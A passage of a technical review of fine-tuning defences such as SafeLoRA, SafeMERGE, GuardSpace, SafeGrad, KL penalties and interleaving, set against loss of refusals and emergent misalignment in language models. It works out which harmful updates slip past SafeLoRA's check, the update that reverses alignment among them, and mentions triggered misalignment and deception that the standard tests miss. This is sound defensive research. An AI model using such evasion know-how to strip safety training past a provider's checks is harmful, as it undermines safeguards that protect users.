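3. Compute CΔW and its cosine similarity to the original update, s = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖‖CΔW‖). The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.
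4. If s is below the threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave ΔW as it is.

A similarity of 1 means that C changes only the size of the update, and the similarity falls as C turns the update further from its original direction. A provider can also skip the threshold and project a fixed number of matrices, starting with those that have the lowest similarity.

Hsu and colleagues generated C in only 0.0086 seconds, while the exact projector took 2.17 seconds, about 250 times as long. Since C(BA) = (CB)A, the provider only has to change B, and the result is still a LoRA adapter of the same rank.

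SafeLoRA keeps the part of the update inside the alignment subspace and discards the rest. It assumes that only changes resembling those made by alignment training can be trusted to be harmless.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose alignment training changed a 2×2 matrix by V = diag(0.4, 0.1), which has 0.4 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then VVᵀ = diag(0.16, 0.01) and ‖V‖ = √0.17 ≈ 0.41, so C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ is about diag(0.39, 0.02).

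The exact projector for this V is the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged, because V's two independent columns span the whole two-dimensional output space. The same is true for a large matrix whenever V has full rank, and we would usually expect the difference between two trained matrices to have full rank. Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact projector reduced the harmfulness of a model trained on harmful examples from 4.66 to 1.18 on a five-point scale. An identity matrix could not have done this, so either their alignment matrices lacked full rank or the numerical inverse was inaccurate.

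The approximation C does change updates. It multiplies an update's component in each output direction by a separate factor, here 0.39 and 0.02, so it isn't a true projector. The factor grows with the square of V's strength in that direction. The table shows the effect on three updates when τ is 0.8.

| Update ΔW | CΔW | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| diag(1, 1) | diag(0.39, 0.02) | 0.75 | Replaced by CΔW |
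| diag(0, 1) | diag(0, 0.02) | 1 | Kept at full size |
| −V = diag(−0.4, −0.1) | diag(−0.16, −0.002) | 0.97 | Kept at full size |

In the first row, C turns the update toward V's stronger direction and shrinks its norm from 1.41 to 0.39. The shrinking could be far more severe in a real model. C scales each output direction by a factor, and for a square matrix the average of these factors equals the root-mean-square size of V's entries. Individual weights in language models are typically a few hundredths in size, and alignment training usually changes them by less than that. Replacing ΔW with CΔW may therefore remove almost all of the update, except in directions where V is unusually strong.

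The second update lies entirely along V's weaker direction, yet it passes with a similarity of 1. The similarity measures only whether C changes the update's direction, and C only rescales an update that lies along one of its eigenvectors. This matters for rank-1 adapters, which shift the output along one direction b. Their similarity is the cosine between b and Cb, so an adapter that shifts the output along one weak direction of V is kept at full size.

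The third update, −V, is the most worrying because adding it to the chat model's weights turns this matrix back into its unaligned version, undoing all of its safety training. It still passes because a subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it. These cases follow from the formulas alone, and experiments are needed to show whether customers' updates resemble them.

### The original results

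Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on three datasets, applying rank-8 LoRA to 64 matrices, two in each of the model's 32 layers. They measured harmfulness with the same 1-to-5 ratings as Qi and colleagues, and also counted replies that contained no standard refusal phrase. For the summarisation dataset, the task score is the overlap with reference summaries. For the other two, it is a rating out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation.

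| Training data | Model | Harmfulness | Replies without a refusal phrase | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 4.66 | 95.8% | 4.54 |
| 100 harmful examples | SafeLoRA | 1.06 | 3.0% | 6.34 |
| 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 2.63 | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples | SafeLoRA | 1.30 | 8.8% | 49.8% |
| About 50,000 ordinary instructions | LoRA | 2.25 | 86.7% | 5.06 |
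| About 50,000 ordinary instructions | SafeLoRA | 1.09 | 6.7% | 5.62 |

The first result is the least informative about projection, although it looks the most impressive. Hsu and colleagues projected all 64 matrices for this dataset, and every score returned almost exactly to the initial model's (1.06, 3.0% and 6.31). Erasing the whole update would have had the same effect. That is a good outcome for a dataset with nothing worth learning, but it doesn't show that projection can separate useful from harmful learning.

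The summarisation result is better evidence, because the initial model scored only 34% on that task. With τ at 0.35, SafeLoRA projected seven matrices, and the model kept nearly all of its new skill while becoming much less harmful. The harm must therefore have depended heavily on those few matrices. Comparing this model with one where the update to the same seven matrices is deleted would test whether the projection itself helped.

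Results for other models were weaker. On the same mixed data, SafeLoRA lowered the harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 1.65 to 1.27, but it had to project about 35% of the matrices instead of 11%. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker alignment, which makes V less informative. In a Gemma model, harmfulness fell from 3.80 to 2.21, but 32% of replies still contained no refusal phrase. The model also lost 3.5 points on the summaries.

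SafeLoRA did not clearly beat interleaving, which adds safe examples to the training set. On the mixed data, interleaving gave harmfulness scores of 1.32 in Llama-2 and 1.24 in Llama-3, about the same as SafeLoRA's. Interleaving failed on the 50,000 ordinary instructions, with a harmfulness score of 2.04, but this was hardly a fair test because Hsu and colleagues used only ten safe examples in every experiment, or 0.02% of that dataset. The scores are also somewhat unstable. The paper gives SafeLoRA's MT-Bench rating after training on these instructions as 5.62 in one place and 6.35 in another.

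The number of matrices to project depends on data that the provider doesn't control. When Hsu and colleagues raised the harmful share of the summarisation data to 30% and 50%, SafeLoRA kept harmfulness at about 1.2 to 1.3, compared with 3.5 and 3.9 without it. But they projected 18 and 34 matrices in these tests instead of seven. A provider that doesn't know the harmful share would need a single threshold that works for every dataset.

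### The need for an unaligned reference

SafeLoRA needs an unaligned model whose weight matrices correspond one-to-one with the aligned model's. A company fine-tuning its own chat model will have the unaligned checkpoint, but anyone else depends on the developer having released it.

A substitute may work when the base model is unavailable. Hsu and colleagues made one by fine-tuning the chat model on a few harmful examples until it stopped refusing harmful requests. When they used it to compute V, the safety scores were very close to those from the official base model. This is a little surprising, because the difference from the base model includes everything that made the chat model follow instructions and hold a conversation, whereas the difference from the harmful model should mostly concern refusal. If both work equally well, the exact content of V may matter less than the method's rationale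 suggests.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, made a similar comparison for Qwen-2-7B. They built V once with the base model and once with a model trained on 500 safety examples. SafeLoRA selected mostly the same matrices in both cases, and the remaining differences looked like a change in the scale of τ. Their appendix describes ordinary instruction-tuned models as aligned enough to define V in one sentence and as not aligned enough in another. They point out that some instruction-tuned models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, have had little safety training. For such a model, V would mostly represent learning to follow instructions.

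### Merging or attenuating instead of projecting

SafeMERGE keeps SafeLoRA's similarity test but changes what happens to a matrix that fails it. The provider first trains a second adapter on harmful requests paired with safe answers. It then replaces each failing update with a weighted average,

αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe.

The best values of α were around 0.7 to 0.8, so the method keeps most of the customer's update even in the matrices that fail. The provider can reuse the safety adapter for every customer of the same model.

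After ordinary maths training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the requests in one harmful-request benchmark. SafeLoRA reduced this to 15.1% and SafeMERGE to 8.8%. Maths accuracy was about 78% in all three cases. For Qwen-2-7B, SafeLoRA hardly helped, reducing unsafe answers from 25.3% to 22.3%, while SafeMERGE reduced them to 8.2%.

SafeMERGE left both models safer than they had been before fine-tuning, when their rates were 11.3% and 18.2%. Projecting a customer's update is unlikely to do that, so the safety adapter must have added new safety training. Interleaving also uses safety data, so it is a fairer comparison than SafeLoRA. With 2,500 safe examples mixed into the maths data, interleaving gave rates of 12.5% for Llama-3.1 and 13.7% for Qwen-2, closer to SafeMERGE's but still worse.

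Djuhera and colleagues also tried selecting matrices by the distance between the original and projected updates instead of by the angle. Maths accuracy in Llama-3.1 then fell to 42.1%. A distance criterion flags large updates whether or not their direction is suspicious, and an L2 penalty has the same weakness.

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, May 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing decision with gradual shrinking. SafeLoRA's C acts only on the output side of an update, so its effect does not depend on which inputs trigger the change. CSULoRA finds the strongest input and output directions of V, keeping enough of each to account for 95% of V's squared size. It then splits the update into four blocks, according to whether its input and output sides lie inside or outside these directions.

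CSULoRA keeps the block that is inside on both sides and multiplies each of the other three by 1/(1 + λ), where

λ = E_block / (E_inside + 0.05 E_total),

and each E is the squared Frobenius norm of a block. A block that is small compared with the inside block stays almost intact, while one that dominates the update shrinks a great deal. This leaves no threshold for the provider to choose for each dataset.

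Suppose V is diag(0.4, 0.05). The first direction holds 98% of V's squared size, so CSULoRA treats only that direction as aligned. For the update diag(1, 1), the inside and outside blocks both have a squared norm of 1. This gives λ = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, and the corrected update is about diag(1, 0.52). For the update diag(0, 1), the inside block is zero, so λ = 1/0.05 = 20, which shrinks the update to about diag(0, 0.05). SafeLoRA would have kept this second update at full size, so CSULoRA fixes one of the two problems in the earlier example. The other problem remains because the update −V still lies almost entirely in the aligned direction.

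To test the method, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two small models on 1,000 unsafe examples mixed with 19,000 ordinary ones that taught the models to follow detailed instructions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: harmful requests not refused | Llama-3.2-3B: instruction-following | Gemma-3-4B: harmful requests not refused | Gemma-3-4B: instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 2.7% | 73.6% | 2.5% | 76.5% |
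| LoRA | 60.6% | 83.0% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% | 80.9% | 4.0% | 85.1% |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% | 79.2% | 1.4% | 85.8% |

CSULoRA restored refusals in both models, but lost about 40% of the improvement in following instructions in Llama and none in Gemma. With the threshold τ at the released code's default of 0.5 for both models, SafeLoRA was nearly as good as CSULoRA in Gemma but ineffective in Llama. At 0.35, the threshold Hsu and colleagues had used, SafeLoRA projected very few matrices and had a negligible effect. A threshold chosen separately for Llama might have worked better, so the comparison mainly shows the risk of using a fixed threshold.

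The results come from one training seed, and refusals were identified by matching answers against a list of refusal phrases. This method doesn't show whether an answer without such a phrase is harmful. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also caution that V may mix safety with other things the model learned during alignment.

### Constraining the update during training

Correcting an update after training can damage what the model learned in the directions that the method removes. Several later methods instead apply the constraint throughout training, so the model can learn the task another way.

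AsFT, by Shuo Yang and colleagues, turns SafeLoRA's idea into a penalty. It treats the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights as a safe direction and penalizes training steps that move the model away from that direction. SaLoRA, by Mingjie Li and colleagues, protects activations instead. It adds a fixed safety module to each adapter to keep the adapter's effect separate from the features the initial model uses on harmful requests. It also sets the adapter's starting values to suit the customer's task.

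Independent comparisons of SaLoRA and AsFT are scarce, and the available scores come from papers proposing rival methods. In the CSULoRA experiments, SaLoRA reduced the share of harmful requests that Llama did not refuse from 60.6% to 40.6%, but for Gemma the share rose from 48.9% to 54.6%. These experiments used SaLoRA's default settings, so tuning might improve its results. AsFT did better in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). With AsFT, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmful score of 8.1% and an average task accuracy of 67.9% across three ordinary tasks. GuardSpace, the method proposed in that paper, reached 2.4% and 69.8%.

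GuardSpace, from October 2025, estimates what to protect from prompts rather than from V. The researchers run the initial model on harmful prompts and record the inputs to every weight matrix. They then look for input directions that none of these recordings use, which together form the null space, and build a projector P onto them. With adapters B and A, each layer computes

h = W′x + BAPx,

where W′ holds frozen weights. For any recorded input x, Px is zero, so the adapter has no effect however training changes A and B.

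For example, suppose every harmful prompt produces an input along (1, 0). Then P = diag(0, 1), and the adapter can respond only to the second number in its input. The toy update from earlier, with rows (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0), responds only to the first number, so P cancels it. P would not change an update with rows (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.4).

GuardSpace avoids the main weakness of freezing layers, where changes to earlier layers can still alter a frozen layer's input. No adapter changes its layer's output on a recorded prompt, so every later layer receives the same input as in the initial model. This guarantee is exact only for the recorded prompts and for other prompts whose inputs use the same directions. The method also needs some directions that the recorded prompts don't use. A large and varied set of harmful prompts is likely to use every direction at least slightly, in which case a provider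 has to treat small values as zero and the guarantee becomes approximate.

GuardSpace also changes how the adapter is initialised. It splits each weight matrix into components ranked by how much they contribute to the layer's output on harmful prompts, freezes the top-ranked ones and builds the initial adapter from the lowest-ranked ones instead of starting from zero. In the main comparison, which fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on grade-school maths problems, GuardSpace had a harmful score of 3.6% and an accuracy of 28%, compared with 14.4% and 26% for AsFT.

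SafeGrad, from August 2025, constrains the direction of each training step. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute one gradient from the customer's data and another from 100 safety examples. If the two have a negative dot product, the customer's gradient works against safety, and they remove the conflicting part:

g′_user = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align.

If g_align is (0, 1) and g_user is (3, −1), the dot product is −1 and the corrected gradient is (3, 0). SafeGrad then adds g_align, the safety gradient, giving (3, 1). The safety gradient comes from a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to harmful requests close to those of the initial model, so SafeGrad combines a projection with a constraint on outputs.

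SafeGrad's main advantage over interleaving is on datasets with a large harmful share. Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, replacing up to a quarter of the 1,000 examples with harmful ones. At 25% harmful data, the harmful score was 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 37.5% with interleaving and 4.2% with SafeGrad. Classification accuracy was about 94% in each case. At 5% harmful data, interleaving and SafeGrad had similar harmful scores, 3.1% and 3.3% respectively.

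It is less clear how much of this protection comes from the projection. Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of only −0.05 between the two gradients when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, the projection removes a component only 5% as long as the customer's gradient. Such small corrections can add up over thousands of steps, but the KL penalty also pulls the model toward its original refusals at every step and may account for much of the protection.

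### Safety gains at equal task learning

A model that learns less of its task often loses less of its safety. Researchers usually choose training settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs somewhat arbitrarily, so a defence can look good simply because it slowed learning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the settings that give the best task accuracy, as a practitioner would, before comparing safety.

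They tested SafeLoRA this way in June 2026 on two Llama and two Qwen models and four tasks with checkable answers, using only harmless training data. For each combination of model and task, they tried two adapter ranks and two choices of matrices and saved the model after each of five epochs. They then picked the most accurate LoRA checkpoint and the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoint. They used Llama Guard to judge the answers to 1,840 harmful requests.

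The table gives the results for the two tasks that required written reasoning.

| Model | Task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA | Unsafe answers, LoRA | Unsafe answers, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Maths | 35.8% | 32.7% | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 68.5% | 67.8% | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B | Maths | 72.8% | 79.1% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Maths | 76.8% | 81.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
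| Llama-3.2-1B | Science | 55.4% | 47.4% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science | 74.1% | 69.9% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | Science | 75.3% | 76.8% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | Science | 77.7% | 75.9% | 5.7% | 9.7% |

In this comparison, SafeLoRA gave fewer unsafe answers without losing accuracy in five of the 16 combinations of model and task. It gave fewer unsafe answers but lost accuracy in six, and was worse on both counts in the other five, though some of these differences are tiny. The results don't vary in any simple way with model family or size, but they are clearly better for maths than for science.

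A provider could instead choose the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint, but this can undo most of the improvement from fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B on maths, it reduced unsafe answers to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%, only 3.8 points above the initial model's 45.9%. The safety gain may also be partly due to selection, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not compare this checkpoint with the safest LoRA checkpoint.

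The other two tasks, multiple-choice and yes/no questions, trained models to answer with a single letter or word, and the models often did the same when given a harmful request. Llama Guard judged many of these meaningless replies unsafe, which inflated the unsafe rate. After multiple-choice training, Qwen-3-4B had an unsafe rate of 48.7% with LoRA and 5.8% with SafeLoRA, by far the largest improvement in the study. Much of that improvement probably came from the model writing coherent sentences again rather than from a return to safe behaviour. Tests of emergent misalignment have the opposite bias, because incoherent answers never count as misaligned.

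The study covers only harmless training data, and LoRA often did little damage to safety. Llama-3.1-8B gave 5.1% unsafe answers before fine-tuning and between 3.6% and 7.8% after it, so a defence had little to repair. SafeLoRA might still be worth using when a dataset contains harmful examples, as in the original summarisation experiment. SafeMERGE, CSULoRA, GuardSpace and SafeGrad have not been compared in this way, although their papers report both task accuracy and safety.

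### Prospects against emergent misalignment

All the results above concern loss of refusal, measured by replies to harmful requests. SafeLoRA is the only one of these methods known to have been tested on emergent misalignment, and Kaczér and colleagues did so as part of a comparison of defences.

SafeLoRA, SafeMERGE's selection step and CSULoRA could in principle apply to either harm, because they examine the weights without using particular prompts. Their success would depend on whether the broadly harmful part of an update lies outside the directions of V. For the rank-1 adapters that produce emergent misalignment, SafeLoRA's decision depends only on the single output direction b. Researchers could compute the similarity for existing misaligned adapters without training new ones.

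SafeGrad and SaLoRA protect the model's behaviour on harmful requests, but emergent misalignment appears in answers to innocent ones. SafeGrad would be simple to adapt by using general questions as its safety examples instead of harmful requests. It would then remove the part of each training step that changes the model's ordinary answers, much like the KL penalty that Turner and colleagues used to keep bad medical advice from spreading to other subjects.

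GuardSpace might help even without such a change. Harmful prompts contain the shared activation component that a rank-1 adapter can use to misalign every answer, so GuardSpace's projector should remove most of that component from the adapter's input on all prompts. Training could then cause broad misalignment only in a less direct way. Fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice with GuardSpace's adapters and then asking it the standard general questions would show whether this happens.

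## The head-to-head test on emergent misalignment

Kaczér and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have compared several of these constraints on emergent misalignment under the same conditions. In August 2025 they tested a KL penalty, LDIFS, SafeLoRA and interleaving. In the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, they left out SafeLoRA, added two other methods and improved the choice of interleaved examples. They note that SafeLoRA projects the update after training, while their study covers defences that act during training. Its omission therefore doesn't indicate that it failed, but the only results for it are from 2025.

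### Design

The researchers trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on each of four datasets: insecure code, and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They used 5,400 of each dataset's 6,000 examples for training. Each dataset also has a matching version with good answers, which shows how much misalignment comes from any training in that domain.

To measure emergent misalignment, they asked each model the eight standard questions in three formats, making 24 prompts. The published percentages are consistent with about 100 answers per prompt. For in-domain misalignment, they used 30 held-out questions from each dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers using the usual thresholds.

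They tried several strengths of each defence and, for the main comparison, chose λ = 0.1 for the KL penalty, λ = 1.0 for LDIFS and τ = 0.3 for SafeLoRA. Interleaving added 5% more data, or about 270 harmless requests with good answers, from the public dataset WildGuardMix.

Each cell in the table gives the general misalignment rate, then the in-domain rate, both in percent. A good defence lowers the first without changing the second.

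| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model, no fine-tuning | 0.08 / 2.96 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.23 | 0.08 / 1.90 |
| No defence | 4.01 / 51.60 | 25.29 / 22.73 | 19.75 / 51.73 | 26.25 / 16.83 |
| LDIFS | 3.64 / 52.98 | 26.75 / 22.03 | 20.21 / 51.27 | 24.42 / 17.70 |
| SafeLoRA | 2.17 / 33.73 | 19.67 / 9.57 | 5.83 / 33.13 | 15.58 / 5.57 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 / 25.69 | 2.21 / 8.73 | 1.58 / 35.77 | 2.04 / 6.57 |
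| Interleaving | 0.58 / 51.69 | 2.33 / 21.20 | 4.42 / 52.00 | 1.38 / 17.23 |

Interleaving came closest to the ideal, cutting general misalignment by 78 to 95% while hardly changing the in-domain rates. The KL penalty cut general misalignment by at least 90% on every dataset, but it also removed between a third and two thirds of the in-domain behaviour.

SafeLoRA and the KL penalty left similar in-domain rates on three of the four datasets, so comparing their general rates there is fair. On legal data, for example, the in-domain rates were 9.57% with SafeLoRA and 8.73% with the KL penalty, while the general rates were 19.67% and 2.21%. The KL penalty, which constrains outputs, prevented far more of the broad misalignment while reducing narrow learning by about the same amount.

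The code results are the least informative. Training on the secure version of the code dataset already produced 1.34% general misalignment, so making the code insecure added less than three percentage points. A defence has much more room to show an effect on the three advice datasets.

### LDIFS at every setting

LDIFS made no clear difference to misalignment on any of the four datasets, at any of the five values of λ from 0.01 to 1.0. After medical training, general misalignment was between 20.21% and 21.67%, compared with 19.75% without a defence, and in-domain misalignment was between 51.27% and 53.27%.

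The LDIFS penalty was probably too weak to have an effect at any of these settings. The KL penalty, by contrast, cut general misalignment on code from 4.01% to 1.08% even at λ = 0.01. A proper test of LDIFS would raise λ until in-domain learning began to suffer, and then measure general misalignment.

If LDIFS did nothing, the differences among its 20 runs are noise. Within each dataset, the runs' general rates differ by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points. SafeLoRA's effect on medical advice is far outside this range, but the gap between the KL penalty and interleaving on security data is not. The share of incoherent answers after code training varies much more across the LDIFS runs, from 19% to 29%. The published configuration lists a single training seed, so variation between seeds could be larger than the variation among these runs.

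### Whether SafeLoRA removed the harm or the training

SafeLoRA replaces an update with its projection wherever the similarity between the two is below τ, so a higher τ changes more of the model. The researchers tried five thresholds on the 7B model. Each cell again shows the general rate, then the in-domain rate.

| τ | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.13 / 50.05 | 26.67 / 21.80 | 20.04 / 53.43 | 25.79 / 16.43 |
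| 0.2 | 4.09 / 54.87 | 27.96 / 20.13 | 16.88 / 54.97 | 26.83 / 18.27 |
| 0.3 | 2.17 / 33.73 | 19.67 / 9.57 | 5.83 / 33.13 | 15.58 / 5.57 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 / 26.58 | 3.46 / 1.05 | 2.21 / 10.21 | 5.46 / 4.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 / 22.33 | 2.71 / 0.73 | 0.92 / 3.48 | 2.62 / 4.05 |

At τ = 0.5, SafeLoRA cut general misalignment by 87 to 95%, about as much as the KL penalty did in the main comparison. But the model also lost nearly all of the bad medical advice it had learned, with the in-domain rate falling from 51.73% to 3.48%. On legal data, that rate fell from 22.73% to 0.73%.

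The incoherence rates show the same pattern. Without a defence, the judge rated 32.07% of the answers to held-out medical questions incoherent, probably in part because bad advice can read as confused. At τ = 0.5 this fell to 0.12%, close to the initial model's 0.04%. So on both measures and both kinds of question, the medical model had mostly returned to its state before fine-tuning. The simplest explanation is that SafeLoRA undid most of the training. This would also fit the algebra of its projection, which can shrink an update to almost nothing.

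The code results may be less selective than they first appear. At τ = 0.5, general misalignment fell to 0.54%, while the model still gave misaligned answers to 22.33% of coding questions. But the model trained on secure code scored 14.64% on the same questions, so much of that 22.33% may not reflect a learned habit of writing insecure code. The KL penalty at λ = 0.03 also reached 0.54% general misalignment, and it kept the rate on coding questions at 50.23%.

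A projection that isolated the broadly harmful part of an update should remove general misalignment before in-domain misalignment. SafeLoRA showed this pattern on medical data, where at τ = 0.3 the model kept 30% of its general misalignment rate and 64% of its in-domain rate. The pattern was reversed on legal data, where the model kept 78% of the general rate and 42% of the in-domain rate, and on security data, where it kept 59% and 33%. The exact percentages are uncertain because each comes from a single run, but the differences are too large to be explained by the noise seen in the LDIFS runs. At least for this model, the alignment matrix V does not seem to consistently separate the broad change from the narrow one.

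SafeLoRA probably didn't make the model more misaligned on legal data at τ = 0.2, although general misalignment rose slightly, from 25.29% to 27.96%. Incoherent answers, which can't count as misaligned, fell from 22.67% to 10.58%, so more answers could count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, the misaligned share was 33% without a defence and 31% with SafeLoRA.

Two experiments could settle whether SafeLoRA is selective. Researchers could multiply the whole adapter by a constant below one, chosen so that its in-domain rate matches that of the SafeLoRA model, and then compare the general rates. If shrinking the adapter worked as well, the directions in V would contribute nothing. They could also train a model on a harmless task and apply SafeLoRA at τ = 0.5, to see whether the model still learns the task at a threshold high enough to prevent most of the harm. The 2025 version ran the harmless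 tasks only at τ = 0.3, where SafeLoRA still left 19.67% general misalignment on legal data.

### Learning harmless tasks

The harmless tasks test whether a defence lets the model learn skills the initial model lacks. One task is arithmetic with swapped operators. At tier 0, the signs have their usual meanings. At tier 1, plus and times swap meanings, so the model should simplify (4 + 2) to 8. Higher tiers change more signs. The other task is answering questions about short texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference.

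| Model | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 40.82 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.00 | 30.00 | 34.30 | 37.68 | 41.60 |
| KL penalty | 48.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 44.55 |
| LDIFS | 36.00 | 29.40 | 34.90 | 37.69 | 39.45 |
| Interleaving | 35.90 | 28.52 | 35.10 | 38.17 | 40.90 |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped operators and scored exactly the same as the initial model on all three swapped tiers, although it did better than any other model on ordinary arithmetic. LDIFS did not prevent the model from learning the swapped operators, which is unsurprising if the penalty was too weak to have any effect. In the 2025 version, the model trained with SafeLoRA at τ = 0.3 also learned them. This shows that a model can still learn a very unfamiliar task under a mild projection, but the same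 projection left much of the broad harm in place.

Kaczér and colleagues explain the KL failure by how far the task is from the initial model's behaviour. That is surely part of it, but a penalty with λ = 0.1 should not block such learning completely. Suppose that the initial model is nearly certain of one token and the data demand another. If p is the current model's probability for the new token, and the penalty measures how badly the current model predicts the initial one's output, the loss on that token is roughly

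−log p − λ log(1 − p).

This is lowest at p = 1/(1 + λ), or 0.91 for λ = 0.1. If the divergence is measured in the other direction, the new token still ends up more likely, unless the initial model gave it almost no probability. A fully trained model should therefore usually choose the new token. Either the training run was too short to reach this minimum, or the penalty was effectively stronger than λ, for instance because the code summed the penalty over tokens but averaged the training loss. The published results include only one λ for this task. A weaker penalty, such as the 0.03 that worked well on insecure code, might have let the model learn the task.

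The KL penalty did no harm on Faroese. The researchers consider this the more realistic task and leave open how much the penalty would matter to real customers. But the Faroese questions may require less change to the model than they seem to, because each answer is a phrase from the supplied text. The initial model's score of zero could partly reflect answers in the wrong format, such as a full sentence instead of the phrase. The Faroese task also mostly adds to what the model knows instead of contradicting it, as the swapped operators do.

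The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Without a defence, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a KL penalty, accuracy reached 87.7% at a strength of 0.1 and 78.3% at 0.3, but fell to 61.3% at 1.0, below its starting level. Interleaving 5% safe data gave 91.3%. The researchers did not test LDIFS or SafeLoRA in this setting.

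### Choosing the interleaved examples

Plain interleaving can make the model less coherent. After training on bad medical advice, 11.21% of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent, and interleaving 50% extra safe data raised this to 29.57%. Part of the apparent benefit could therefore come from the scoring, but not much, because interleaving 5% safe data still reduced misalignment after security training from 33% to about 2% when only coherent answers were counted.

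The 2026 version's best method, called Interleaving++, chooses safe examples that a misaligned model would find unlikely. It scores each candidate by

(L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_aligned is the aligned model's average loss on the answer, L_mis is the average loss over several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. An answer with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 would score about 0.5. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test, so the method has to work on a kind of bad data that it has not seen. Many of the top-scoring examples turned out to be refusals, which made the model's ordinary answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out by keyword.

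With 5% extra data, Interleaving++ reduced general misalignment on the 7B model to between 0.30% and 1.48%, an average reduction of 94.3%. In-domain rates stayed about the same as without a defence, and incoherence was lower on every dataset. The selection also takes little compute. The researchers estimate 0.7 GPU-hours to score 10,000 candidates for a 7B model, compared with about 80 GPU-hours for 100 customers' training runs.

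The other new methods are preventive steering and inoculation prompting. Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards, so the weights need to change less to produce that direction. This lowered general misalignment by 96.6% on average, slightly more than Interleaving++, but the model also learned much less of the legal, medical and security behaviour. In the reinforcement-learning test, accuracy fell to 38.3% at the same steering strength. Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant. It was much less effective on the 7B model, leaving 16.46% general misalignment after legal training.

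Results for the larger Qwen2.5-32B cover the KL penalty, the interleaving variants and the two new methods, but not LDIFS or SafeLoRA. Without a defence, the larger model was more misaligned, at 35 to 41% on the three advice datasets. The KL penalty reduced this to 2.50 to 5.83%, again with a large loss of in-domain behaviour. Interleaving++ at 5% left misalignment at 4.01 to 7.89%, so the larger model needed more safe data.

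At 20% extra data, a simpler variant called on-policy interleaving did about as well as Interleaving++ on the larger model and kept it more coherent. It uses harmless requests with answers written by the initial model. On-policy interleaving left between 0% and 2.25% general misalignment, with at most 0.75% of answers incoherent, while Interleaving++ left between 0.29% and 1.30%, with 7 to 9% incoherent. For a provider with a large model, the initial model's own answers may be the better choice, and selecting them doesn't require deliberately misaligned models.

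Interleaving has a built-in advantage because it includes questions from outside the customer's dataset in the loss, so training directly encourages the model to keep behaving well on such questions. The KL penalty in this study acts only on the customer's own examples, whereas Turner and colleagues applied a more selective KL penalty to examples outside the training domain. Comparing the KL penalty with interleaving on the same general requests would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of prompts.

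### Limits of the comparison

Nearly all of these results are single training runs on one model family. Kaczér and colleagues report two sets of figures for the KL penalty on legal data, and the general rates differ by up to 1.1 points. Repeating a subset of the judging with GPT-4o changed the absolute scores but not the ranking of the methods. The eight general questions are a narrow test, even with many answers to each. Domingues and colleagues found that rates on those questions explained only 28% of the variation in deception between fine-tuned models, so a defence could bring the standard rate close to zero and leave the model more deceptive than before.

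The prompts also contain nothing that resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues showed that some interventions produce models that pass the standard questions but misbehave when a prompt has the right trigger. Interleaving might produce such a model if it taught the model to behave well in ordinary conversation but badly whenever the context looked like an insecure-code request. SafeLoRA may shorten the update in a way that hides the misalignment only until further training lengthens it again. The study didn't test for either problem.

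All the misaligned models were trained for one pass through the data, and results after one pass may not predict those after five. *BLOCK-EM* showed that a defence can hold for one pass and fail later. By contrast, when Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained on harmless tasks, safety generally fell in the first two passes and then partly recovered. That study measured answers to harmful requests, so the same pattern may not hold for emergent misalignment.

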